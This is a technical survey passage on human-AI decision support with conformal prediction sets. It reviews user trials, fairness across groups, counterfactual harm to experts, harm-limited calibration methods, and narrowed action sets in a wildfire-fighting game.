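On the three deferred images, lenient lists misled people almost as often as strict ones would have. For a photograph of a forest, the ordinary set held willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. People shown lists like this could have named any other label, but 93% of the time they chose a wrong one from the list. Judging by the reported averages, people who got no suggestions were right on about 28% of these images.

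### Sets against a single recommendation

In another lenient trial, Babbar and colleagues showed 18 CIFAR-100 images to 30 people, half of whom saw conformal sets and half the classifier's top label. The top label was wrong for six images, while the sets contained the true label for all 18. Even so, both groups were right 76% of the time.

People trusted the classifier more when it gave sets than when it gave single labels (an average of 8.0 versus 5.9 out of 10), and they also rated the sets more useful. This trial found no difference in accuracy, although Babbar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that sets improve team performance. Higher trust without higher accuracy could be a drawback, because people readily followed the misleading lists.

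*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* reports a much larger lenient trial, with 599 people and 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no predictions, the top label, the top ten labels or a conformal set with α = 0.05. Each person labelled 16 images, of which four were familiar, resembling the classifier's training images, and 12 were unfamiliar because the researchers had added severe blur, snow or frost. Half of each kind were easy for the classifier and half were hard.

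Average accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The three averages with predictions are similar, but results differed greatly between kinds of image. The next table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model, with a dash where they state no figure.

| Images | Average set size | No predictions | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
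|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For the easy unfamiliar images, the top label was always right, so every extra label was a distraction, and people did worst with conformal sets. For the hard unfamiliar images with shorter sets, the top label was always wrong, while the top ten contained the true label for 60% of images and the conformal sets for 90%. People were most accurate with conformal sets, less accurate with the top ten, and least accurate with the top label alone, which left them worse off than people who saw no labels.

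Long sets helped much less. When the sets for hard unfamiliar images averaged 91 labels, they still contained the true label 90% of the time, but people who used them did no better than people without predictions. On hard familiar images, accuracy with conformal sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 52.

The small overall advantage of conformal sets depends on the mix of images. Three-quarters of the images were unfamiliar and half were hard, whereas most images in ordinary use would probably be easy and familiar. The coverage guarantee also doesn't extend to unfamiliar images. Coverage stayed high on them because the classifier spread its probability over many labels. If the images changed in another way, the classifier might assign high probability to wrong labels and produce short sets that omit the true one.

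People often treated these lenient lists as though they were strict. On the unfamiliar images, 48% of people shown conformal sets chose every answer from the set, compared with 25% of those shown the top ten labels and 3% of those shown only the top label. This may be partly because the sets contained the true label more often. Searching among 1,000 labels also takes more effort than picking one from a list.

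### Sets against fixed-length lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports the most direct comparison between conformal sets and fixed-length lists. The researchers recruited 450 people for three tasks:

- naming an everyday object photographed from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 labels)
- identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels)
- deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a company (20 labels)

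For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels and 50 saw conformal prediction sets. The system was lenient, so participants could choose labels outside the list they saw. The researchers set α so that both kinds of list had about the same coverage, and told participants how often the lists contained the right answer. The table gives the effects on accuracy in Cohen's d.

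| Task | Top three over no help | Conformal over no help | Conformal over top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the gain from top-three lists in the object task. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the name task.

The advantage over fixed-length lists came largely from sets with one label, where people were most accurate. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers used a less efficient scoring rule that kept coverage the same but lengthened the average set from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. For sets of the same size, people were about equally accurate under both rules, but the less efficient rule produced fewer sets with one label.

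The trial does not show whether conformal sets are better than single recommendations, because no group saw only the top label. On two of the three tasks, the classifier alone did better than people with any form of help. In the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with conformal sets. The combination of people and classifier did better than either alone only in the object task.

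People given conformal sets chose from them about as often as the stated coverage implied. In the object task, they chose from the sets 95% of the time when told that the sets contained the correct answer 94% of the time. People given top-three lists chose from them 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that the varying length of conformal sets may help people see when to trust them. But people could match the stated rate while rejecting sets that contained the correct answer, so the rate alone doesn't show good judgement.

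For strict systems, Straitouri and colleagues made a similar comparison in their simulation with CIFAR-10H. For each of three classifiers, they compared conformal sets, with α chosen by their search method, to the best fixed-length list. Working alone, the simulated expert was right 94.7% of the time.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Best top-k list | Conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
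| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Conformal sets cut experts' error rate by at least half compared with the best top-k lists. An expert restricted to a list of one label would only match the classifier's accuracy, so the best lists must have held at least two labels, even for images the classifier labelled with high confidence. Conformal sets could offer one label for those images and more for the others.

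The simulation probably exaggerates this advantage. Under the multinomial logit, the simulated expert sometimes confuses cat with dog even when the photograph is clear. Real people rarely make this mistake, so they have less need of a one-label conformal set to prevent it.

Researchers could make the same comparison with the real answers in ImageNet16H-PS, which cover strict lists of every length.

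### Why the trials disagree

The lenient trials found that a list can help when the top label is wrong, but their results differ on whether conformal sets are generally better than simpler displays. The trials differ most in list length. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* used at most 20 labels, and its conformal sets were shorter on average than the top-three lists it compared them with. The trial with 1,000 labels compared top-ten lists with conformal sets that sometimes averaged more than 90 labels. Those sets had their largest advantage over simpler displays on hard images, where they included the true label much more often than the top label was correct. The advantage disappeared on easy images.

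The displays also gave people different information. In the trial with 1,000 labels, the top-one and top-ten displays showed the classifier's confidence in each label, but the conformal sets did not. Some people said they trusted high-confidence predictions more. This may have helped the simpler displays on easy images, where the confidence scores were reliable. The trial with top-three lists showed no confidence scores for individual labels, so the length of the conformal sets gave people an extra signal.

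Babbar and colleagues compared prediction sets with single recommendations using only 15 people in each group. A comparison that small can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and the advantage of conformal sets over top-three lists was smaller, between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. Their result is therefore compatible with prediction sets being usefully better than single recommendations, or worse by a similar amount.

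The choice of images also affects what a study can show. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* criticises Babbar and colleagues for picking images by hand, because the test images are then not drawn in the same way as the calibration set, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. The trial with 1,000 labels also selected images to balance difficulty and set size, so it is good for comparing kinds of image but less useful for predicting average accuracy in practice.

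### Diagnosis lists in medicine

In 2021, Jain and colleagues tested a skin-condition tool that gave physicians and nurses a list of possible diagnoses but let them choose others. The clinicians' diagnoses were better with the tool than without it, but this comparison doesn't show whether a list helps more than its first entry alone.

Levy and colleagues (2021), cited by Straitouri and colleagues, studied clinical text annotation and concluded that suggesting several labels may improve overall accuracy more than suggesting one. They also observed that good results depend on experts knowing when to choose a label the system did not suggest.

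A ranked diagnosis list shows the doctor which conditions the AI considers possible and which it considers most likely. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* withheld the classifier's ranking, so its results may not carry over to ranked lists. In the trial with 1,000 labels, the sets were ordered by confidence, and half of the 26 people with sets who said they trusted the predictions concentrated on the top suggestions. A doctor who does this gets something close to a single recommendation with a few alternatives.

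Ranking the list could help when the first diagnosis is usually right, but it could also draw the doctor towards the AI's mistakes. In Donahue and colleagues' model, this effect can eliminate the benefit of a list. A trial could measure the effect of ranking by giving clinicians the same list ranked and unranked.

### Unequal benefits between groups

An average gain can hide large differences between kinds of case. In the object task, the classifier was particularly bad at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people given conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people working alone. If the classifier is less accurate for some groups of patients or job applicants, its lists could also put those groups at a disadvantage.

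Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this with 600 participants in a lenient system (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024). The three tasks were to identify people's occupations from photographs, to identify them from short biographies, and to recognise emotions in recorded speech. They grouped the people in the photographs by age, and those in the biographies and recordings by gender.

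For each task, 50 participants worked without help and 50 used each of three kinds of prediction set, all with about 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal sets used one threshold for all groups, while equal-coverage sets used a separate threshold for each group. Average-k sets used a probability cutoff that fixes the average set size but lacks the conformal guarantee.

Cresswell and colleagues expected equal coverage across groups to make outcomes less equal, although many researchers have treated it as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. With one threshold for all groups, the sets tend to contain the true label less often for groups that are harder to classify. Equalizing coverage requires larger sets for these groups and allows smaller ones for easier groups. People choose more accurately from smaller sets, so the easier groups benefit more.

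The results supported this prediction. Cresswell and colleagues measured each group's benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with sets divided by the odds without them. The last column of the table shows the largest benefit divided by the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
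| Photographs | Ordinary conformal | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary conformal | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Speech | Ordinary conformal | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
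| Speech | Equal coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Speech | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, benefits were less equal across groups with equal-coverage sets than with ordinary ones. In the photograph task, equal-coverage sets raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for younger people, whom the classifier recognised best, and lowered them by 9% for older people. The 9% drop was not statistically significant, and Cresswell and colleagues present these odds ratios as descriptive, not as formal tests. Finding the same pattern in three separate datasets strengthens the evidence.

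Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups sets of similar average size instead. This advice rests on a correlation, since none of their participants used sets designed to equalise size. The biography task is also a clear exception to that correlation. Its average-k sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, but the benefits were as unequal as they were with equal-coverage sets.

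Their measure also compares gains in accuracy rather than final accuracy. If a system most helped the group with the lowest accuracy, the gap in accuracy would narrow, but the system would still score as unfair on the ratio. A designer who wants equal accuracy would also need to consider each group's accuracy without the system.

Equal set sizes could be more harmful in a strict system, where a group's accuracy can't exceed its coverage. If equally long lists contain the true label less often for blurred photographs than for clear ones, equal coverage would raise the accuracy limit for the blurred ones but also give the expert longer lists for them. The better choice depends on how accurately people choose from those longer lists, which a designer would have to measure for each group.

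## Harm to experts who would have been right alone

A strict system can make experts more accurate on average and still turn some of their right answers into wrong ones. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm and measure how often it happens:

counterfactual harm = P(expert right alone and wrong with the system)

In the opposite case, an expert who would have been wrong alone is right with the system. The change in average accuracy is the share of cases helped minus the share harmed, so a small improvement could come from a few gains and no harms, or from many gains and slightly fewer harms.

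### Gains and losses behind an average

In the earlier three-label example, offering only dog and cat raised accuracy from 49% to 60%. The table splits each change in accuracy into gains and losses, compared with an expert who chooses from all three labels. It assumes that experts who would have been right alone are still right whenever the true label is on the list.

| Labels offered | Wrong alone, right with the list | Right alone, wrong with the list | Change in accuracy |
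|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 26.7% | 36.0% | −9.3 points |
| Bear, dog | 6.7% | 15.0% | −8.3 points |
| Bear, cat | 6.7% | 21.0% | −14.3 points |
| Dog, cat | 24.0% | 13.3% | +10.7 points |

When the list contains only dog and cat, all the losses are on photographs of bears. The expert alone would have recognised a third of the bears, but cannot choose "bear" from this list. More than one answer in eight therefore changes from right to wrong, even though the list is the most accurate one available.

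*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example of the same problem. Half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second treatment cures 80% of patients and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients. According to the paper, doctors consistently prefer the first treatment.

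### Which answer to start from

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened after someone acted with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a placebo. For a shortlist, the natural default is to let the expert work alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez point out that a designer using this definition would have to put the shortlist into use, and perhaps harm people, to find out how harmful it is. They therefore start from an answer the expert gave alone and ask what the same expert would have answered with the shortlist.

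Averaged over all cases, the two definitions give the same number, because both count cases in which the expert is right alone and wrong with the system. Richens and colleagues can also calculate expected harm before anyone acts, but only with a causal model, which nobody has for an expert looking at a photograph. In practice, harm is easier to identify from experts' unaided answers. If an expert was right alone and the list would have omitted that answer, a strict system would certainly have caused harm. When an expert has to choose from a list without the true label, the wrong answer doesn't show whether they would have been right alone.

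### What unaided answers can reveal

Suppose experts label 1,000 photographs alone, and the designer then works out which prediction set each photograph would have received:

| | Set contains the true label | Set omits the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right alone | 730 | 40 |
| Expert wrong alone | 170 | 60 |

The system would have harmed the 40 cases in the top right. It might also have harmed some of the 730 in the top left, depending on how people react to a shorter list. Counterfactual monotonicity is the assumption that an expert who is right with a longer list stays right with any shorter one that contains the true label. Under this assumption, the system would have harmed none of the 730, so harm is exactly 4%.

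On this assumption, harm cannot exceed the miscoverage rate, so a designer who wants at most 5% harm could set α to 0.05. This is stricter than necessary, because some of the time when the sets omit the true label, the experts would have been wrong alone too. In the example, the sets omit the true label 10% of the time but cause harm only 4% of the time.

No experiment can check counterfactual monotonicity, so Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez also work out what follows from interventional monotonicity, which says only that shorter sets containing the true label don't lower average accuracy. The 4% is then a lower bound:

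P(right alone, set omits the true label) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone, set omits the true label) + P(wrong alone, set contains the true label)

The upper limit on harm includes the number of cases in which the expert was wrong alone, because that number limits how many errors can remain when the set contains the true label. In the example, experts alone were right in 730 of these 900 cases, so with the sets they would be right in at least 730 and wrong in at most 170. All 170 errors could come from experts who would have been right alone, while everyone who was wrong alone switches to the right answer. Average accuracy wouldn't show this. Harm could therefore be as high as 40 + 170 cases, or 21%.

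The gap between the bounds is often large because it nearly equals the expert's error rate when coverage is high. In the photograph task at noise level 110, the upper bound on harm for systems using VGG-19 was about 23% at every threshold, including the one that always offers all 16 labels and so can't cause harm. The bound is therefore too loose to show that any of these systems keeps harm below 5%.

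Answers from people using the system could narrow the range of possible harm. If experts in the example were wrong in only 100 of the 900 cases where the set contains the true label, harm would be at most 14%. A designer could collect these answers on past cases, where mistakes would affect nobody.

### Keeping harm within a limit

The designer chooses a harm limit, the highest counterfactual harm they will accept, and looks for thresholds that respect it. The method of Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit other kinds of average loss besides missed labels. Under counterfactual monotonicity, it works as follows:

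1. Collect n calibration cases with known answers, and have experts answer them alone.
2. For each threshold, count the harmed cases, in which the expert was right and the set omits the true label.
3. Accept the threshold if (harmed cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than the harm limit.

The 1 is added because the system might harm the next case. The table shows how many harmed calibration cases the rule allows.

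| Calibration cases | 1% limit | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 4 |
| 120 | 0 | 5 |
| 500 | 4 | 24 |
| 1,200 | 11 | 59 |

With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold can pass at the 1% limit, even if it removes nothing.

Longer lists never increase the number of harmed cases, so if one threshold passes, every threshold that gives longer lists passes too. The designer can then pick the most accurate of these. Although choosing α for accuracy after looking at the calibration data can break an ordinary coverage guarantee, the harm guarantee still holds, because no passing threshold causes more harm than the one that gives the shortest lists.

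Like the coverage guarantee, the guarantee on harm holds only on average over calibration sets. If a threshold harms 2% of cases overall, about 9% of calibration sets of 120 cases would contain no harmed cases, and the threshold would then pass at the 1% limit.

Under interventional monotonicity, the designer has to control the upper bound instead. As lists get longer, one of its two terms falls because the lists omit fewer true labels, while the other rises because they contain more of the labels that experts missed alone. The designer divides the limit between the two terms and accepts only thresholds that keep each term within its share. For experts who are often wrong alone, there may be no such threshold.

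### What the experiments found

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez tested the method with VGG-19 and four other classifiers on the ImageNet16H photographs, using harm limits of 1% and 5%. They calibrated it on a random tenth of the photographs and tested it on the rest. At noise level 110, three of the five classifiers were less accurate than people working alone. In the main tests, the researchers assumed counterfactual monotonicity, so they counted harm only when the set omitted a label that someone had correctly given alone. This would miss any harm that smaller sets cause by confusing people.

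The researchers tried thresholds in steps of 0.001, and every system that removed labels caused some harm, even those that removed only labels with probabilities below 0.1%. The thresholds that the method accepted usually kept harm within the limit on the test photographs. The method rejected some thresholds that would also have kept harm within the limit, but it did so less often with more calibration data.

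At noise level 110, the most accurate systems did not meet the 1% limit on harm. They probably missed it narrowly, because the researchers note elsewhere that thresholds with harm close to 1% had the highest accuracy. If so, a 5% limit would have lowered accuracy little, if at all. On the clearer photographs, at levels 80 and 95, there was hardly any conflict between raising accuracy and limiting harm.

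Tuning for accuracy seems to avoid most of the harm in this task. If VGG-19 always offered only its top label, harm would be the share of photographs that people get right and the classifier gets wrong. The reported accuracies and the 23% upper bound imply that this share is about 8%, compared with about 1% harm for the most accurate lists. Tuning for accuracy may not limit harm as well in other tasks, since the most accurate list in the three-label example caused 13.3% harm.

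The results were similar with a different scoring rule and with real answers from people using prediction sets, but they all come from one collection of distorted photographs.

### Whether average harm is the right thing to limit

Like accuracy, an average harm limit counts every mistake equally. Suppose one skin photograph in 200 shows a melanoma. Leaving melanoma off every list could harm at most 0.5% of cases, so a system that did this might meet a 1% limit even though no doctor using it could diagnose a melanoma. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting errors by their consequences.

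*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) addresses a similar problem in choosing clinical actions from prediction sets. The designer lists the severe conditions in advance, and the method measures how often patients with those conditions receive a harmful action. The designer of a shortlist could likewise set a separate harm limit for melanoma, but this would require far more data. A 1% limit requires at least 99 melanoma cases, which means about 20,000 photographs unless the designer seeks out melanomas.

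Average harm can also be low when one group is harmed much more often than others. If a system harms 5.5% of cases in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 0.5% of everyone else's, overall harm is only 1%. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but would again require more calibration data. Harm also varies between experts. With α = 0.05, an expert who would be right alone in 80% of the missed cases loses four right answers in every 100 cases, while one who would be right in 20% of them loses one. The best experts may therefore have the most reason to object to a strict system, even if it helps their colleagues.

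Some harm may be acceptable if enough other people gain. Before anyone knows whose condition the list will omit, each patient has a better chance of a correct diagnosis with the more accurate system, and so has a reason to prefer it. This argument is much weaker when we can predict who will be harmed. A patient with a rare condition that the classifier seldom lists has a worse chance from the start, and other patients' gains don't compensate for that.

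As a compromise, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting an extra penalty for harm when comparing actions. In the three-label example, the list of dog and cat gains 1.8 right answers for each one it loses. A designer who weighs one lost answer as heavily as 1.5 gained answers would use this list, but one who weighs it as heavily as 2 would not. A fixed harm limit of 5% would rule out the list however large the gains were.

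Jin and Egami (2026) argue in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* that better average outcomes may not be enough in medicine and public policy. Their method limits the probability of giving a treatment to someone it would harm by treating each person only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. Similarly, a shortlist system could restrict the expert only when harm seemed unlikely and otherwise offer every label. It would need data on how the restriction affects people's answers, ideally from a randomised experiment.

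### Letting the expert propose labels first

A strict system usually removes labels without knowing what the expert thinks. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a method in which the expert first names a set of plausible labels, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The designer sets two targets: the AI should rarely remove the true label when the expert's set contains it, and should add it at some minimum rate when the expert's set omits it.

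The paper proves that the smallest sets meeting both targets use one probability cutoff for labels the expert proposed and another for all other labels. Suppose the AI keeps a proposed label if its probability is at least 2% and adds a new one if its probability is at least 35%. For the blurred photograph in the earlier example, the classifier gave bear 55%, dog 40%, cat 5% and boat 0%. If the expert proposes cat and boat, the AI removes boat, adds bear and dog, and keeps cat, which it would have left out at 5% if the expert hadn't proposed it.

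To find the cutoffs, the designer splits the calibration cases by whether the expert's set contained the true label and computes a conformal threshold from each part. This definition of harm covers only cases in which the expert's set contained the true label. If those make up 80% of cases, a 5% limit on harm allows the AI to remove the true label in 4% of all cases.

The table shows coverage followed by average set size on ImageNet16H. The AI's own conformal sets had the same target coverage as the joint sets, so the useful comparison between them is size.

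| Noise level | Human proposal | Human set | Joint set | AI's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | One label | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
| 95 | Two labels | 96.1%, 2.00 | 98.3%, 1.77 | 98.3%, 2.10 |
| 125 | One label | 72.5%, 1.00 | 88.2%, 1.36 | 88.3%, 1.48 |
| 125 | Two labels | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |

At level 125, the AI could remove at most 5% of the true labels that people had proposed and had to add at least 70% of those they had missed. (The paper prints 0.70 as the permitted failure rate, but the coverage figures fit only if it is the success rate.)

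These results are weak evidence about individual experts. The human sets hold the most common answers from several people, who are collectively more accurate than one person. Nobody saw a joint set or chose a final answer from one. In the paper's test on medical diagnosis, both the patient records and the "human" diagnoses came from a synthetic dataset.

If a strict system used these joint sets, experts could usually still give an answer they had thought of. That would address much of the complaint about harm, but every case would take more work. Experts might also start proposing long lists to protect their favourite answers. To account for people adapting to the AI, the paper includes a version that adjusts the cutoffs after each case. With a 5% limit, each wrongly removed label loosens the cutoff 19 times as much as each correctly kept one tightens it, so the error rate settles at about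 5% even if people change their habits.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations in which the person and the AI revise their sets over several rounds. The user decides what counts as harm. For example, the AI might have to keep a true label that the person named in any round, or only one that the person named in two consecutive rounds.

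They tested this with 50 people who each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered images. Participants saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. They then saw the AI's set, looked at the image again for half a second, and revised their range. After the AI updated its set, they gave a final range. They did not have to stay within the AI's set.

With one version of the AI, participants whose first range contained the right number dropped that number 35.3% of the time when the AI left it out, and 5.1% of the time when the AI included it. Part of this difference may arise because the AI made more mistakes on confusing images. However, when Noorani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an AI with a harm limit of either 5% or 30%, those given the 30% limit were more likely to abandon right answers.

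When the AI's set left out the right answer, participants who had already chosen that answer on their own kept it about two-thirds of the time, whereas a strict system would have ruled it out every time. The 5.1% is also a slight reason to doubt counterfactual monotonicity, because some people gave up the right answer even when the AI's set included it. Looking at the image a second time could also have made them switch, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI's sets were the cause.

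## Limiting the actions open to a person in multi-step decisions

Unlike the answers in the photograph task, many real decisions affect the ones that follow. For example, where a fire chief sends the only crew affects where the forest is burning an hour later.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) adapted strict systems to multi-step decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. At each step, an AI agent (a program trained to do the whole task itself) picks a short list of actions, called an action set, and the person must take one of them. The peer-reviewed version appeared in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

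### What changes when one decision leads to the next

Coverage needs a new definition here because a photograph has one true label, while a fire may have several equally good places to send water. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) offer one for single medical decisions, in which a set covers a patient if it contains at least one of the best treatments. They warn that such a set can also contain much worse treatments, so coverage is a weaker guide to how the patient will fare.

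The risk of leaving out every good action also grows with the number of steps. If each action set has a 95% chance of containing a good action, and the steps are independent, only 36% of 20-step tasks will have a good action available at every step. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a bad restriction early on can let the fire reach dense forest and make every later choice harder.

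This dependence also breaks the ordinary coverage guarantee, which needs new cases to resemble the calibration cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a robot that plans using a language model and asks a person to choose whenever its prediction set holds more than one next step. The method calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each by the model's lowest confidence in a right step. If those confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 over a three-step task, the task's score is 0.3. A threshold computed from these scores gives sets that contain the right step at every point in, say, 95% of tasks. The robot then completes at least that share, provided people always choose correctly from the set. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to tasks with several acceptable plans.

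Another approach is to offer every action that is nearly as good as the best one. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) show that small losses can add up under this approach, because the usual measure of an action's value assumes perfect decisions afterwards. If each set admits any action that loses at most 5% of the achievable value by this measure, a person who takes the worst permitted action ten times in a row could end up with only 60% of that value. Tang and colleagues instead judge each action as though the person will take the worst permitted action at every later step. They applied their method to records of 20,940 patients with sepsis. With a 5% margin, half of the health states got more than one recommended treatment, but no clinicians chose from these sets.

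### How the system builds an action set

The method of Straitouri and colleagues repeats these steps until the task ends:

1. The agent estimates the total future reward from each available action.
2. The system rescales these estimates to scores between 0 and 1.
3. It draws a small random number and adds it to every score except the highest.
4. It offers the top action and every other action whose score is now within ε of the top one.
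5. The person takes one of these actions, which changes the situation.

The parameter ε controls how many actions the person can choose from. At ε = 1 the set contains every action, and at ε = 0 it nearly always contains only the agent's highest-scoring action, unless another action scores almost the same.

The agent's estimates assume that the agent will make all the later decisions, but a person will make them. Tang and colleagues identified this weakness. Choosing ε by how well people do over complete tasks accounts for the problem on average, but a set can still include an action that only the agent could follow up well.

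The random number is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which was 0.01 in the experiment. The table shows how often an action that scores 0.12 below the best enters the set.

| ε | Without the random number | With the random number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 4.6% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 31.7% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 100% |

Without randomness, a tiny change in ε can suddenly add an action to the set, and one extra action can change everything that follows. With randomness, a tiny change in ε only makes the action slightly more likely to appear. Straitouri and colleagues prove that people's average total reward V then changes smoothly:

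|V(ε) − V(ε′)| ≤ L × |ε − ε′|, where L = 2√2 × r ÷ (σ√π × (1 − γ)²)

Here r is the largest possible gain or loss in one step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The limit doesn't depend on the number of actions. A larger σ makes performance smoother but also allows more actions that the agent rates poorly.

### Searching for the best ε

In the photograph task, one answer could reveal how the expert would have done with several other sets. That shortcut doesn't carry over to sequences, because a different choice at the first step would have led to situations that nobody saw. Straitouri and colleagues use smoothness instead. If people do badly at ε = 0.75, they probably also do badly at 0.74 and 0.76, so the search can skip those values:

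1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people complete the task several times at the midpoint of each.
2. Drop any interval whose average result is too far below the best. The margin allows for chance and for better values elsewhere in the interval.
3. Halve the remaining intervals and test the new midpoints with more attempts, until the budget runs out.

With the settings Straitouri and colleagues tested, each midpoint gets four attempts in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. When they simulated the search with recorded results, it found better values of ε than a method that spread the same number of attempts evenly over 100 intervals. However, the run they show in detail used 30,000 attempts, almost twice as many as they collected from people.

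The support for the search comes from the simulation, because the theory gives little assurance about these tests. With σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula for L gives about 1.6 million times the largest one-step reward, whereas the search used an assumed value of 150. Straitouri and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the chosen ε falls short of the best, but at their settings the formula for the probability that this limit fails gives a number above 1.

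### The wildfire game

The game takes place on a grid of 100 forest tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt. Every other burning tile may spread the fire to its healthy neighbours, and burns out after three steps. Each healthy tile shows between one and nine trees, and more trees mean a higher risk of catching fire. With five trees, each burning neighbour has a 50% chance of setting the tile alight, so two burning neighbours together have a 75% chance. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

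The agent was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. Players with action sets saw all the burning tiles, but the ones they couldn't choose were faded.

Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people through Prolific. After a tutorial and a comprehension check, each played ten games, for 16,000 in total. The researchers tested about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each, and each participant played at several randomly chosen values. Games at ε = 1 measured how well people do alone. Participants earned £9 per hour, and the top 10% earned double.

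With the best ε, people's average total reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent's. The total reward is roughly minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so these percentages amount to cuts in the number of tiles lost. If people alone lost 50 tiles per game, the results would look like this:

| Player | Tiles lost |
|---|---|
| People alone | 50.0 |
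| Agent alone | 36.0 |
| People with the best action sets | 35.2 |

The starting figure of 50 is only an illustration, because Straitouri and colleagues show the actual averages in a graph without stating them.

People did best with ε around 0.1, which limited them to tiles that the agent rated nearly as highly as its top choice. For values between 0.08 and 0.12, their results differed significantly from the agent's (t-test, p = 0.01). If that p-value applied to the 2.31% gain, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6% to 4.1%. Even this may be too optimistic, because the researchers picked the best values after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a gain, and because games played by the same person aren't fully independent.

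### Whether the gain justifies keeping a person

Judged by performance alone, the case for keeping a person in this game is weak. Replacing people with the agent would cut losses by about 28%, while giving people action sets cuts them by about 30%, so the agent alone provides roughly 94% of the improvement. Keeping people and giving them action sets can't save more than about 2.3 additional tiles per game, even if the agent loses the whole forest.

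In a real fire, burning even 2% less forest might easily cover a dispatcher's wages. But the agent in this experiment was a fairly small network, so a designer would first want to know whether a better agent could achieve the same gain for less money.

It is also unclear whether the gain required human judgement. Before the main study, Straitouri and colleagues simulated players who followed simple rules, such as putting out the tile whose healthy neighbours had the most trees. They used these players to choose σ and the range of ε to test, but they don't report whether the simulated players beat the agent when choosing from its action sets. If the simulated players did, a program could take the person's place. For such comparisons, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest using the average result of picking at random from each set as a baseline.

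### How the game differs from classification

| | Photograph task | Wildfire game |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | One true label | Often several tiles |
| If the best option is missing | The answer is certainly wrong | The fire may spread further |
| Effect on later choices | None | Changes every later step |
| Feedback | The true label | Tiles lost over the whole game |
| AI's lead over people alone | 84.8% accuracy compared with 76.0% | About 28% fewer tiles lost |

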